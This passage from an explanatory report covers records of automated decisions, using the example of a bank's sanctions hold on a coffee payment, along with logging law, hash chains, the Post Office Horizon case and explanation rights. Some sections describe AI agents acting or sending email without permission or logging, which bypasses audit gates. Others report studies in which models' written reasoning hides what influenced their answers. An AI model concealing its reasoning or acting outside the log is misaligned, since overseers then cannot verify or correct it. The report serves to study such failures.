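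| 7. What does the result not establish? | Bound | That the ship is under sanctions or that the seller did anything wrong |
| 8. What must stay true for it to hold? | Bound, challenge | The MARINA STAR remains on the list, and nobody has shown that the ships are different |
| 9. Can a reader re-derive it? | Re-derive | Yes, with filter version 4.2 and the stored names, list and settings |
| 10. How can someone challenge it? | Challenge | Send proof of the ship's identity to Mei Tan, sanctions review desk |

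Without the list version, a reader cannot re-derive the hold, because the MARINA STAR may no longer be on the list. The reader also needs the filter version to know which formula to use, since the two described earlier score these names at 0.909 and 0.952. Without the threshold, the reader cannot tell what a score of 0.91 was compared with. The score is easier to replace, because anyone with the names and the formula can calculate it, but the reader then has no original figure to check the result against. Without the rule, a reader who knows the score and the threshold still might not know that 0.85 was enough to stop a payment.

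Other omissions from the record also make the decision harder to challenge. If the bank leaves out the data it consulted, the seller cannot see that the filter compared only names and ignored the IMO number on the bill of lading, which would have shown whether the match was correct. If the bank leaves out the authority, the seller does not know who is responsible for the procedure. If there is no route of challenge, the seller may have conclusive proof but nowhere to send it.

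The record needs a start time to show how long the seller has waited, and an expiry so that a stop meant to last until somebody checks the alert doesn't continue indefinitely. The bank cannot safely release the money automatically at 17:00 because the match might be real, so this record requires a senior officer to make a decision at expiry. The seventh answer limits the hold's effect by warning another bank not to treat an unchecked alert as evidence against the ship.

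The removal test is an argument that Brandes has not tried on readers. Nobody yet knows whether people given a sufficient record understand or challenge decisions better than people given an ordinary one. Brandes also wrote the ten questions with his own existing format in mind, so other ways of dividing the answers may work just as well.

### What software can check

A bank that stores thousands of these records will want software to reject the bad ones. Brandes separates four properties that are easy to confuse in designing such a check. *Conformance* means that the record has the required form, which software can test. *Adequacy* means that the answers are specific enough to use, which only a reader can judge. *Fidelity* means that the record is true, which nobody can establish from the record alone. The *merits* concern whether the decision was right. A sufficient record needs adequacy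 and fidelity, but it can describe a wrong decision, since one purpose of the record is to help a reviewer find the error.

Brandes tested what software can detect by writing three artificial records and making 164 damaged copies, each with one defect. The standard check, which compares a record with a formal description of its fields, rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required top-level section but accepted the other 113. Of these, 60 had an empty field where an answer belonged, 23 lacked a field needed for that type of decision, and 30 contained a contradiction, such as a citation to evidence that the record did not list. Three further checks caught all 113.

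Brandes had designed both the defects and the checks, so neither result shows how well software would perform on real records. In a simpler and more informative experiment, Brandes emptied every field that the format allowed to be empty. The standard check still accepted the result, even though all 19 fields that should have held answers to the ten questions were blank.

The further checks also have limits. Five sample records that came with the format passed all of them, although they used identical wording for the route of challenge in cases as different as a disputed label and a software approval. Another test used a rule that covered changes to a clinical trial only after enrolment had begun. A record in which a system applied the rule to an earlier change passed every check. A human reader could find the mistake by comparing the dates, but software could find it only if somebody wrote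 a check for that rule.

### What online platforms record

The largest public collection of records like these comes from online platforms. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a service that removes a post or suspends an account must give the user a statement of reasons. Online platforms also send a version without personal data to a public database run by the European Commission. By 16 November 2026 the database listed more than 4.7 billion statements.

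Brandes compared the ten questions with the 35 fields in the database's format. The format had room for full answers to four questions: the material used, who decided, the rule, and the result with its duration. Two others, what was asserted and what the result does not establish, could be answered only in part. The format had no field for the other four: why the matter was unsettled, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone could re-derive it, and how to challenge it.

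The last gap is smaller than it looks, because the law requires platforms to tell users how to seek redress. The missing field shows only that the public database leaves this information out. Brandes did not examine the statements that users receive.

Brandes then read 25 real statements, one from each of 25 platforms. All identified the decider and the result. But 18 did not explain in their free text why the item fell under the rule, although the format has a field for this, and a stricter reading raised the number to 24. In one of the better statements, the platform wrote that a browser extension had requested two named permissions it did not use. Another platform had filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty", which a check for blank fields would accept.

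The sample is small, and 23 of the statements came from a single day. A language model graded the sample and Brandes checked the grades, without an independent human coder. The sample therefore cannot give a reliable failure rate for the database, but it shows that platforms can fill in a required field without answering the question.

### Replay

*Replay* is a practical way to re-derive an automated decision. It means running the same system version on the same stored inputs to check whether the result is the same. For example, the edit-distance filter should score the MARIN STAR at 0.909 every time. If the replay gives 0.952, the bank has probably recorded the wrong version or changed the formula without recording the change.

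Replay is harder if the bank uses a language model to compare names. The bank may rent the model from a company that later changes or withdraws it, and an exact version number is then little help. Language models also usually choose each word partly at random. Developers can reduce this randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, as Seck does for steps that sort cases into categories. Even then, small differences in how the hardware calculates can change an answer.

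A different result on replay therefore does not prove that the record is wrong. If a model would hold the coffee payment in 80% of runs, one replay in five will contradict an accurate record. A reviewer learns more by running the model many times, which would show that the hold on the seller's money depended partly on chance.

Chains of agents make the problem worse. One agent may fetch documents, another interpret them and a third combine the results into a decision. If each of five steps has a 95% chance of repeating its output, and the steps are independent, the chain has a 77% chance of repeating (0.95⁵). Guda and colleagues found they had to record the messages between agents, because records of the separate model calls did not show which document contributed to which result.

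Authority can also change partway through a task. Tallam (2026) points out in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* that one agent may delegate work to another without making clear whose permissions apply, and that a permission may end before the task does. In these cases, the fourth answer in the record needs an entry for each step.

Agents often consult outside tools as well, such as a register of ships. The register may give a different answer next month, so the bank has to keep the original reply. Guda and colleagues' published procedure logs only a *hash* of each reply, a short code calculated from its contents. A hash can show whether a stored copy has changed, but nobody can recover the reply from it.

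A record can satisfy the ninth question of Brandes's test by stating that nobody can re-derive the decision and explaining why. For a decision by a language model, the bank should at least keep the exact input and output and identify the steps that may give a different result if rerun.

### A gate for incomplete records

An organisation can check the record before the decision takes effect. Guda and colleagues describe a gate that does this for credit applications. Each case has its own number, and every event in the case enters a permanent ledger with that number and a place in the sequence. When the system reaches a decision, the gate collects the events and looks for gaps. It also checks that

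- the agents used only the tools their role allowed;
- they followed a policy that was approved and in force;
- no personal data reached the language model;
- the ledger contains a decision and the steps that led to it.

If anything is missing or wrong, the case goes to a person. Otherwise the decision takes effect.

Guda and colleagues prove that the gate passes a case exactly when the case meets their conditions. The proof's most important assumption is that agents can call tools and models only through the controlled path. If an agent looks up the MARIN STAR with a separate script that does not write to the ledger, the lookup leaves no gap in the sequence, because an event receives a number only when it enters the ledger. The gate may then approve a record that omits the lookup. Guda and colleagues regard such bypasses as the main practical danger. The proof also assumes that the ledger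 is secure and that the lists of permitted tools and current policies are correct.

The credit business's compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but the agents could not use the new policy until a person approved it. Until then, they kept demanding the extra check from people who no longer needed it. Internal audit found the problem, which the system's own monitoring had missed. A gate that treated the old policy as approved would have passed all these cases. Guda and colleagues suggest sending cases to a person whenever a newer policy is awaiting approval. A bank could do the same with alerts that arise while it is loading a new sanctions list.

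About four in five applications in this business went through automatically on the same day, and the rest went to human review, which took up to a week. The paper does not report how many of the reviewed applications had incomplete records, so the delay caused by checking for complete records is unknown.

The gate is less protective in a sanctions hold. It spares a credit applicant with an incomplete record from automatic refusal, but the coffee seller's payment has already stopped and stays stopped when the case goes to a person. A bank that uses such a gate should therefore review holds with incomplete records first, or the seller will wait longer because of the bank's poor record-keeping.

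### How long to keep records

Laws on how long to keep records differ widely, partly because they serve different purposes. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* sets more detailed requirements for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. These details would also be useful for a sanctions alert, although a bank's name filter is not this kind of system.

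Article 19 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires companies that provide high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Financial institutions that provide such systems keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems, according to the appliedAI Institute's guide *Record Keeping*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, says that late technical standards and national supervisory arrangements made compliance harder than expected.

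US sanctions rules require records to be kept for much longer. Greenberg Traurig's *US Treasury Extends Recordkeeping Requirement for Economic Sanctions Compliance to 10 Years* quotes the duty to keep a "full and accurate record" of each transaction subject to the rules. OFAC's final rule in the Federal Register (2025) confirmed that the minimum period rose from five years to ten in March 2025. Congress had doubled the time limit for prosecuting or penalising many sanctions violations, and OFAC wanted records kept for as long as a case could be brought.

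Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires records to be kept for three years for automated systems that materially influence important decisions about individuals in areas such as jobs, housing and credit. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it.

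| Law | Who keeps the records | What they keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and users of high-risk systems | Automatically generated logs | Six months |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and users of covered systems | Records that show compliance, such as version numbers and lists of changes | Three years |
| US sanctions rules | Anyone engaging in a transaction subject to the rules | A full and accurate record of the transaction | Ten years |

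Six months is short compared with the time it can take to discover a fault. The rule in Colorado's benefits system that denied Medicaid to cancer patients went uncorrected for about two years. Logs of the first refusals could have been deleted long before then.

A long retention period does not guarantee useful records either. The US record-keeping duty concerns the transaction and does not specifically mention the filter's version, threshold or score. A bank might also doubt whether the duty covers a payment that turned out to be unrelated to sanctions, though an innocent seller needs the record of such a payment. Colorado's law would not help the seller, because it excludes technology used for sanctions compliance.

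### Cost and privacy

Companies have objected to the burden of keeping more records. One commenter on the ten-year rule asked OFAC for more time to buy storage and change procedures. OFAC refused, saying firms had already had six months' notice since it published the rule.

Storing the decision records alone should be cheap. If the bank in the earlier example screened 100,000 names every banking day, it would have about 2,000 alerts a day. At 5 kilobytes of text per record, that is 10 megabytes a day, or about 25 gigabytes over ten years, with 250 banking days a year. The bank can keep one copy of each list version and refer to it in every record. Names that raise no alert need only a short log entry, with enough detail to rerun the check if the bank later finds that the filter missed someone.

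Copies of shipping documents take up more space, and staff time costs more than either. The credit business had to change all its tools just to add a case number. With that number, though, an auditor can retrieve one case without searching the whole ledger, so reconstructing a decision doesn't take more work with each year of stored data.

Privacy is the more serious objection. Cobbe and colleagues warn that detailed records can expose people if they leak, and may attract the police or surveillance agencies. They add that recording everything can make review harder, because the useful facts become hard to find. For the MARIN STAR, the bank needs to record the ship's name and IMO number, but not the seller's whole customer file. It can also restrict access, log who opens the record and replace personal names with codes. Guda and colleagues used such codes before sending data to a language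 model, and kept the key inside the business. The model then lacked the context to decide some unusual cases, which went to human reviewers.

These precautions do not resolve the conflict between laws that require storing records and those that require deleting them. Another commenter told OFAC that an EU directive against money laundering requires banks to delete transaction records five years after a customer relationship ends. OFAC acknowledged the tension but kept its ten-year rule, adding that its enforcement guidelines allow it to consider conflicts with foreign law when assessing an apparent violation. A bank subject to both rules may therefore have to delete a record in Europe that OFAC can still request.

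## Whether a decision record can be trusted

A bank that keeps every record for ten years may be keeping some false ones, and it can't find them by checking only the records' form. Suppose the record of the coffee payment says that an analyst compared the two ships' IMO numbers at 15:10, and gives the analyst's name and conclusion. The entry would look the same if the analyst had never opened the ship register. To detect a false entry like this, a reviewer needs evidence from outside the record, such as the register's list of searches.

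Trust in a decision record depends on three properties. *Fidelity* means that the stated reason is the real one, *integrity* means that nobody has altered the record since it was written, and *completeness* means that nothing relevant is missing. An unaltered record can still omit a relevant phone call or give a reason that somebody thought of after the decision.

Brandes's format stores both the time of the decision and the time the record was created, and one of his checks measures the gap between them. This helps only if nobody can change the times later.

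### Hash chains

A hash is a short code calculated from a document's contents, and it changes if anyone alters even one character. In a *hash chain*, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so its own hash depends on everything earlier in the log. Here is an invented chain for the coffee payment, with hashes cut to four characters.

| Entry | Event | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
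|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 November, 10:42: filter holds the payment | None | a41f |
| 2 | 3 November, 15:10: analyst clears the ship | a41f | 7c09 |
| 3 | 4 November, 16:30: bank releases the payment | 7c09 | e2b6 |

The analyst cleared the ship on the first afternoon, but the bank kept the money for another day. Suppose an employee tries to hide the delay by changing the time in entry 2 to 16:10 on 4 November. The hash of entry 2 becomes, say, 51d8, while entry 3 still contains the old hash, 7c09. Anyone who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch.

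Someone with full control of the log could also rewrite entry 3 to contain 51d8 and calculate a new final hash, 9b30, making the whole chain consistent again. The change would show only if somebody outside the bank already held the old final hash, e2b6. A bank can therefore send its latest hash to an auditor every hour. The auditor learns nothing about the customers from the hash, but can later detect a change to any entry made before it was sent. Entries made since the last hash was sent do not yet have this protection.

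*Auditable Agents* (2026) ranks log protection on four levels, the lowest being no protection. An append-only log prevents people from deleting or reordering entries, a hash-chained log exposes changes to them, and a signed log lets an outsider verify them without relying on the system that produced them. Only two of the existing approaches the paper surveyed offered tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. Even a signed log still needs an outside copy, because whoever holds the signing key can rewrite the log and sign it again.

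Even the strongest level covers only what somebody logged. If the carrier had phoned at noon on 3 November with the MARIN STAR's IMO number and nobody had logged the call, the three hashes would still be consistent and the auditor's copy would match. The seller could not tell from the record that the bank had received the decisive fact three hours before it cleared the ship. A hash chain also preserves false entries as securely as true ones.

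### Events that nobody logged

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that an organisation cannot show that its records are complete if it alone writes them. The proof compares two possible histories of the same month. In one, an AI agent sends two emails, both with permission. In the other, it sends the same two emails and then a third, which it neither has permission to send nor logs. The log is identical in both histories, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both. The claim "Every email had permission" is true in the first history and false in the second, so an auditor who wants never to be wrong can only call it undecidable. Signatures, hash chains and outside copies of the hashes make no difference, because they protect only the entries that the organisation submits, which do not include the third email.

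Disproving such a claim is easier. One email without permission is enough, provided that the auditor also has a complete list of the permissions.

Zhao describes an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's signed, hash-chained log for March contains three external emails with attachments. The mail gateway, a server that all outgoing email must pass through, recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Until another record identifies the sender, nobody can tell whether the agent broke the rule.

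Another email in the example has an approval recorded only in the log of the agent's own chat window. The separate server that issues permissions has no matching entry. Zhao treats this as a violation if the server's log is complete. If the firm had lost that log, the verdict would again be undecidable, because the server could have issued a permission that the surviving records don't show. The distinction matters for establishing who made a decision, because a system's own record of its approvals is weak evidence that they were given.

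Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues on the logs that agent software keeps about itself. They introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the software's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

A bank could check its log against the records of the network that delivers its payment messages, as with the mail gateway. If the network delivered 5,000 messages in a day and the bank's log accounts for 4,990, the bank has ten payments to explain. The bank should also look for log entries that match no message. This comparison tests the log's completeness but reveals little about its fidelity, because it would not show why the bank held the coffee payment.

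The proof uses a simplified model in which the independent writer is accurate, the audited party cannot alter that writer's records, and other teams within the same firm count as independent. An exporter in a dispute with a bank might not regard the bank's IT department as independent. Zhao has not yet tested the method on real records, but the negative result does not depend on such a test. That result applies to laws as well as to firms. For example, the logging duty in the EU's AI Act does not specify which records, written by whom, would settle a particular claim.

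### Post Office Horizon

The gravest known failure of this kind involved an ordinary accounting system, Horizon, which Fujitsu built for the British Post Office and which came into use in 1999. Subpostmasters, most of them self-employed, ran the local branches and had to repay any shortfall in their accounts. When Horizon wrongly showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money and often prosecuted. The Law Gazette reports more than 900 convictions for theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015.

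Software faults caused many of the shortfalls. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports that the Post Office knew of faults that a subpostmaster would not have noticed, and did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted. Fujitsu staff could also insert transactions into a branch's accounts remotely, without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and some of these looked as if the branch had made them. The Post Office denied for years that this was possible.

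In December 2019 the High Court, ruling on a claim by about 550 subpostmasters, found that remote changes were possible and that the original version of Horizon had not been "remotely robust". In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems. Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024. The public inquiry published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors. The Post Office still maintained that Horizon's data were always accurate.

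Horizon produced many records, and they looked complete to a court. Subpostmasters had no independent record of what Fujitsu did to their accounts, and they could not search the system themselves. A hash chain would have exposed a later change to an existing entry, but not a new transaction that Fujitsu inserted in the branch's name, because the chain would have included it like any other entry.

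Some victims of an older Post Office system, Capture, have even less evidence to draw on. Capture ran on floppy disks in individual branches, and the Post Office at first said it had no information about it. Campaigners had to gather details from people who came forward. In March 2026 the first Capture case was heading to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing it.

### The presumption that computers work

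A change in English law made Horizon's records harder to dispute. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer-produced document in evidence to show that there were no reasonable grounds to suspect that improper use had made it inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office had supported repeal, warning that prosecutions of subpostmasters might fail on the section's technical requirements.

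Courts now presume that a computer was working correctly. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence on reform, explains that a defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty. The prosecution must then prove that it was working. But the organisation that runs the software usually holds the evidence of a fault. Solicitors Journal cites Paul Marshall's argument that the Law Commission wrongly assumed that operators cause most computer errors and can see most of them.

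The presumption's role in causing the Horizon convictions is disputed. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, an article on a website about the case, says that, as far as its author knows, nobody ever quoted the presumption in proceedings against a subpostmaster. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the press release for the 2025 consultation, blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. It adds that no change to the presumption could stop a party from misleading a court.

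Section 69 would have required the Post Office to present some evidence about Horizon's condition in each contested case, and the defence could have questioned whoever gave it. Under the presumption, the Post Office did not have to present any such evidence until a subpostmaster found a fault. The ministry is right that a dishonest prosecutor could also have given false assurances under section 69, but it accepts that a change could leave defendants better able to examine computer evidence. Its main concern is delay, since prosecutions for fraud, rape and driving offences now rely heavily on digital material. It therefore suggests limiting reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and leaving out text messages and photographs.

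The consultation closed in April 2025, and the ministry's page still showed no outcome in September 2026. Members of the House of Lords have tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69 but withdrew the amendment after the debate (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). In March she proposed abolishing the presumption and having court rules provide a reasonable opportunity to challenge computer evidence. By then, according to Parallel Parliament, peers expected the government to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which would leave the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron asked how a person harmed by a software fault could make a case without proper access to the system. New procedural rules will help little unless they give such a person a way to make that case.

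### A language model's stated reasons

Horizon's accounts were wrong about what had happened. When a language model makes or prepares a decision, the record can be right about what happened but wrong about why. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. They generate this text in the same way as the rest of their output, and nothing guarantees that it includes everything that influenced the answer. It is still tempting to store the text as the reason for the decision, because it already exists and anyone can read it. Researchers call the reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer.

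Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so a more detailed explanation was not more trustworthy.

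*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) uses questions without hints. For example, the researchers asked models whether one thing was larger than another, and separately asked the question with the two things swapped. Some models answered yes both times and gave a plausible argument for each answer. The rate of such contradictions ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Claude's reasoning looked unreliable in one study and almost flawless in the other, but the two studies measure different failures, and neither gives a general rate at which a model's explanations are false.

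The difficulty of the task also matters. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment with hints so complicated that a model had to work through them in writing. The reasoning then nearly always revealed that the model had used the hint. This is encouraging for long calculations, but a model can compare MARIN STAR with MARINA STAR without written working. A bank that stored the model's explanation of that comparison would be relying on it in the kind of task where it is least likely to show how the model reached its result. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

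An argument similar to Zhao's about logs applies to a model's written reasoning. If the reasoning mentions only the similar names, the bank can't tell from the text whether the destination also influenced the answer. The bank can learn more by changing one fact and comparing many runs of each version. If the model holds the coffee payment in 80% of runs when the destination is Alexandria but in only 30% when it is Rotterdam, the destination influenced the decision, even if the explanation doesn't mention it. However, the bank can use this method to test only the influences that somebody thinks of.

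The decision record should therefore label the model's text something like "reasoning generated by the model", not "the reason". The bank's reason should combine a rule that a person has approved with facts that someone else can verify. For example, the bank could write, "The bill of lading gives no IMO number, and our procedure requires one when a ship's name resembles a listed name." The seller can check and answer that, and it is a good reason for the hold even if nobody can tell how the model arrived at its score. But if the bank adds such a sentence after the model has decided on other grounds, the record has the same defect as one that an official invents after a complaint.

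### How record-keeping changes behaviour

People also write records, knowing that others will read them. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) builds on Philip Agre's 1993 account of how organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it. It uses the term "accountability capture" to mean the similar changes that follow when an organisation keeps records to answer for its algorithmic systems. The organisation must divide the work into recordable steps and get staff to follow them, and staff then begin to work with the record in mind.

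A bank might, for example, require analysts to log when they start and finish each alert. The coffee seller could then see where the delay arose. But managers could also use these times to rank analysts, which would give the analysts a motive to close alerts quickly, as internal targets did at the wholesale bank.

Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 87 worked in organisations that recorded information about their systems automatically, and 47 in organisations that still kept some records by hand. Fifty-eight respondents agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them called the changes positive. They mentioned better compliance, efficiency and staff wellbeing, and some said that colleagues had become more careful when entering orders and customer details.

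In the same survey, 23 respondents said that employees had pushed back against record-keeping or tried to evade it. Some described colleagues who became depressed or less focused, and one wrote of an "Orwellian feeling". This may be partly because some organisations used the records to monitor or improve staff performance, as 47 respondents said theirs did. An analyst has less reason to be frank about a mistake if the record will also count in a performance review.

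There is less evidence of falsified records than later citations suggest. Brandes cites the survey by Chappidi and colleagues as showing that some respondents described colleagues who adjusted the timing of records or falsified them, but Chappidi and colleagues write only that people *may* alter timing, write favourable descriptions or falsify entries. In the closest first-hand report, one respondent had seen people change large amounts of information to meet performance targets and change it back after an audit.

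The positive answers need similar caution. Chappidi and colleagues recruited through an online platform, relied on self-reports, and heard mostly from people with five years or less in their roles. Respondents who called a change positive were judging its effect on their organisation, and a more efficient office does not necessarily keep more accurate records. Only 16 said their organisation had found problems in its records, such as missing details or inconsistencies, but an organisation finds such problems only if it checks for them. The survey is good evidence that record-keeping changes how people work and that those who notice a change mostly welcome it, but it cannot show how often people falsify records.

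Chappidi and colleagues suggest that organisations restrict the use of these records for monitoring staff, and regularly check that the recorded categories still describe the work. To follow the first suggestion, a bank could let reviewers see how long each alert took but keep individual analysts' times out of their appraisals. A hash chain with outside copies would also have exposed the changes made around the audit, since the original entries and the later edits would have left traces. It would not detect an analyst who ticks "IMO numbers compared" without comparing them. To catch that, the bank would have to sample cleared alerts, look the ships up again and check the register's list of searches.

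## What the affected party must be told

Even an accurate and complete record of the hold on the coffee payment doesn't help the seller if it stays in the bank's files. The seller needs to know that the bank has stopped the payment, because a held payment looks much like a slow one. It needs to know that software made the match, or it may assume that an official has accused it of something. It also needs to know why the bank held the payment, because otherwise it has no reason to think that a ship's seven-digit number would settle the matter.

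Many people lack this information. In a survey that the Dutch data protection regulator published in April 2026, nearly two in five respondents did not know they could ask for human intervention in fully automated decisions, according to PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026). The regulator also examined 29 debt collection agencies that year. Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026) reports that agencies used AI and social media to estimate whether debtors would pay, and that some made decisions with no human involvement, which the regulator says the law forbids. The regulator also fined Uber €825 million for automatically closing drivers' accounts without telling them, according to Hart van Nederland's *Privacywaakhond legt Uber boete van 825 miljoen euro op*, and Uber is appealing.

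### Notice, explanation and justification

*Notice* is the information that a system made, or helped to make, a decision about the affected party. An *explanation* is an account of how the system reached the result. A *justification* is a set of reasons why the result, or the rule behind it, is acceptable.

For the coffee payment, notice would be a message that the bank's sanctions filter had held $400,000 on 3 November. The explanation would add that the filter compares ships' names, gave MARIN STAR a score of 0.91 against a listed name, and holds any payment that scores 0.85 or more. The seller could accept all of this and still object that a bank that has the ship's IMO number should check it before holding a payment. The bank would then need a justification. It might reply that its software cannot reliably read numbers from scanned documents, which the seller could dispute.

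Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* describes a US policy that gave those affected only minimal notice. In March 2025 the State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups, and would revoke the visas of those the tool identified. News outlets reported 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. Officials at first cited a 1952 immigration statute and later mentioned only a criminal records check. They gave students no evidence and did not explain how the tool contributed to the decisions.

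Pamuk asks whether it would help to publish the phrases that the tool treats as signs of terrorist sympathy. A student could then see which post the tool had flagged, but would still not know why anyone thought that phrase was a fair test. Pamuk therefore wants governments to justify the whole system, including how it distributes benefits and burdens, by standards that the public has settled politically. Such a justification would help voters and journalists more than a student who faces deportation next week and needs to know about one post.

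### Sanctions alerts on credit reports

*TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, decided by the US Supreme Court in 2021, concerned a sanctions check even cruder than the one in the coffee example. In 2002 TransUnion, one of the three big American credit reporting agencies, began offering lenders an extra service that compared a consumer's name with OFAC's list. The software checked only first and last names, not dates of birth. If both names matched, TransUnion put an alert on the credit report. Thousands of law-abiding Americans share a first and last name with someone on the list.

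In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, with his wife and father-in-law to buy a car. The dealer ran a credit check and received an alert that Ramirez's name matched one in OFAC's database. A salesman told Ramirez that the dealership would not sell him the car because his name was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought it in her own name.

Ramirez asked TransUnion for his credit file the next day. TransUnion sent the file with a summary of his legal rights, as the law required, but left out the alert. A day later it sent a second letter disclosing that his name was a potential match for names on OFAC's list, but left out the summary of rights, which explained how to dispute an error. He needed both letters to learn that there was something to dispute and how to dispute it. Ramirez consulted a lawyer and cancelled a holiday in Mexico.

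He sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act on behalf of 8,185 people to whom TransUnion had sent similar letters in the first seven months of 2011. They claimed that TransUnion had not taken reasonable steps to ensure accuracy, disclosed the whole file on request, or included the summary of rights with each disclosure. The jury agreed and awarded each person $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, more than $60 million in all. An appeals court reduced the total to about $40 million.

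The Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that most of the class could not recover damages. To sue in federal court, a person must have suffered a concrete harm, and a breach of a statute is not enough by itself. TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 class members to potential creditors during the period. The majority compared this to defamation, so these people could sue over the inaccurate alerts. For the other 6,332, the alert had stayed in TransUnion's files, which the majority compared to an insulting letter left in the writer's desk drawer. There had been a risk that a lender would see the alert, but these class members had not shown that a lender did see it or that the risk itself had harmed them.

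The majority held that only Ramirez had shown any harm from the letters. The class's lawyers had presented no evidence that any other member had opened the letters, been confused by them, or lost a chance to correct the file. Justice Thomas, in dissent, considered it common sense that a letter linking someone to terrorists and drug traffickers does harm.

The majority ruled on who may claim damages in a federal court and did not approve the letters. But its test is hard to meet when the complaint is about missing information, because people who never learn that they can dispute an alert will seldom have evidence that they tried to. The class's lawyers could have called more members to testify about how they had reacted, but for most people with a claim worth about $1,000, gathering such evidence costs more than they could win.

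### The right to an explanation in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision that a computer makes alone. The Court of Justice of the EU explained what this phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When CK asked why, the agency gave her a score and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". But this information suggested that her credit was very good. The agency refused to say more, citing a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled against it in October 2019, but the Vienna authorities responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that CK already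 had enough information.

CK went back to court, which appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to tell her. The expert's list included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the agency would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

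The Court of Justice instead required the agency to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how they led to the result. Neither a formula alone nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency must give this explanation even if the calculation is complex. The Court reasoned that people cannot effectively use their right to contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. It also held that the agency must explain why the assessment behind the refusal differed from the favourable score it had shown CK.

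Trade secrets can limit the explanation, but a regulator or court decides by how much. The company must show it the information it wants to protect, and the regulator or court weighs the interests in each case. The same applies to data about other people, such as the scores on the expert's list. Austria had a law that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk, but the Court ruled that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion.

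This lets companies protect real secrets without making the right useless. Its main weakness is that a short, plain-language explanation is hard to check. CK had already received one that did not fit the facts, and she found out only because the phone company had refused her. A regulator or judge with access to the formula could detect the mismatch, but only if somebody brought a case. CK's case concerned a contract worth €10 a month, and more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling and the Court's judgment.

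The right would be of little use in the coffee sale because the GDPR protects only individuals, and the seller is a company. A response could also come too late. A bank has five banking days to examine the documents under a letter of credit, but an organisation normally has a month to respond to a request and can take two more if the case is complex, according to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026).

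### Models that nobody can explain

The Court assumed that a company can explain its system if it has to. In draft guidance published in April 2026, the Dutch regulator questioned this. It ranked systems by how easily people can understand them, as PPC Land describes. Its simplest example predicts the price of a house in Groningen:

price = 100,000 + 5,000 × floor area in square metres.

An 80-square-metre house is valued at €500,000, and anyone can see that each extra square metre adds €5,000. The coffee bank's edit-distance filter is nearly as simple.

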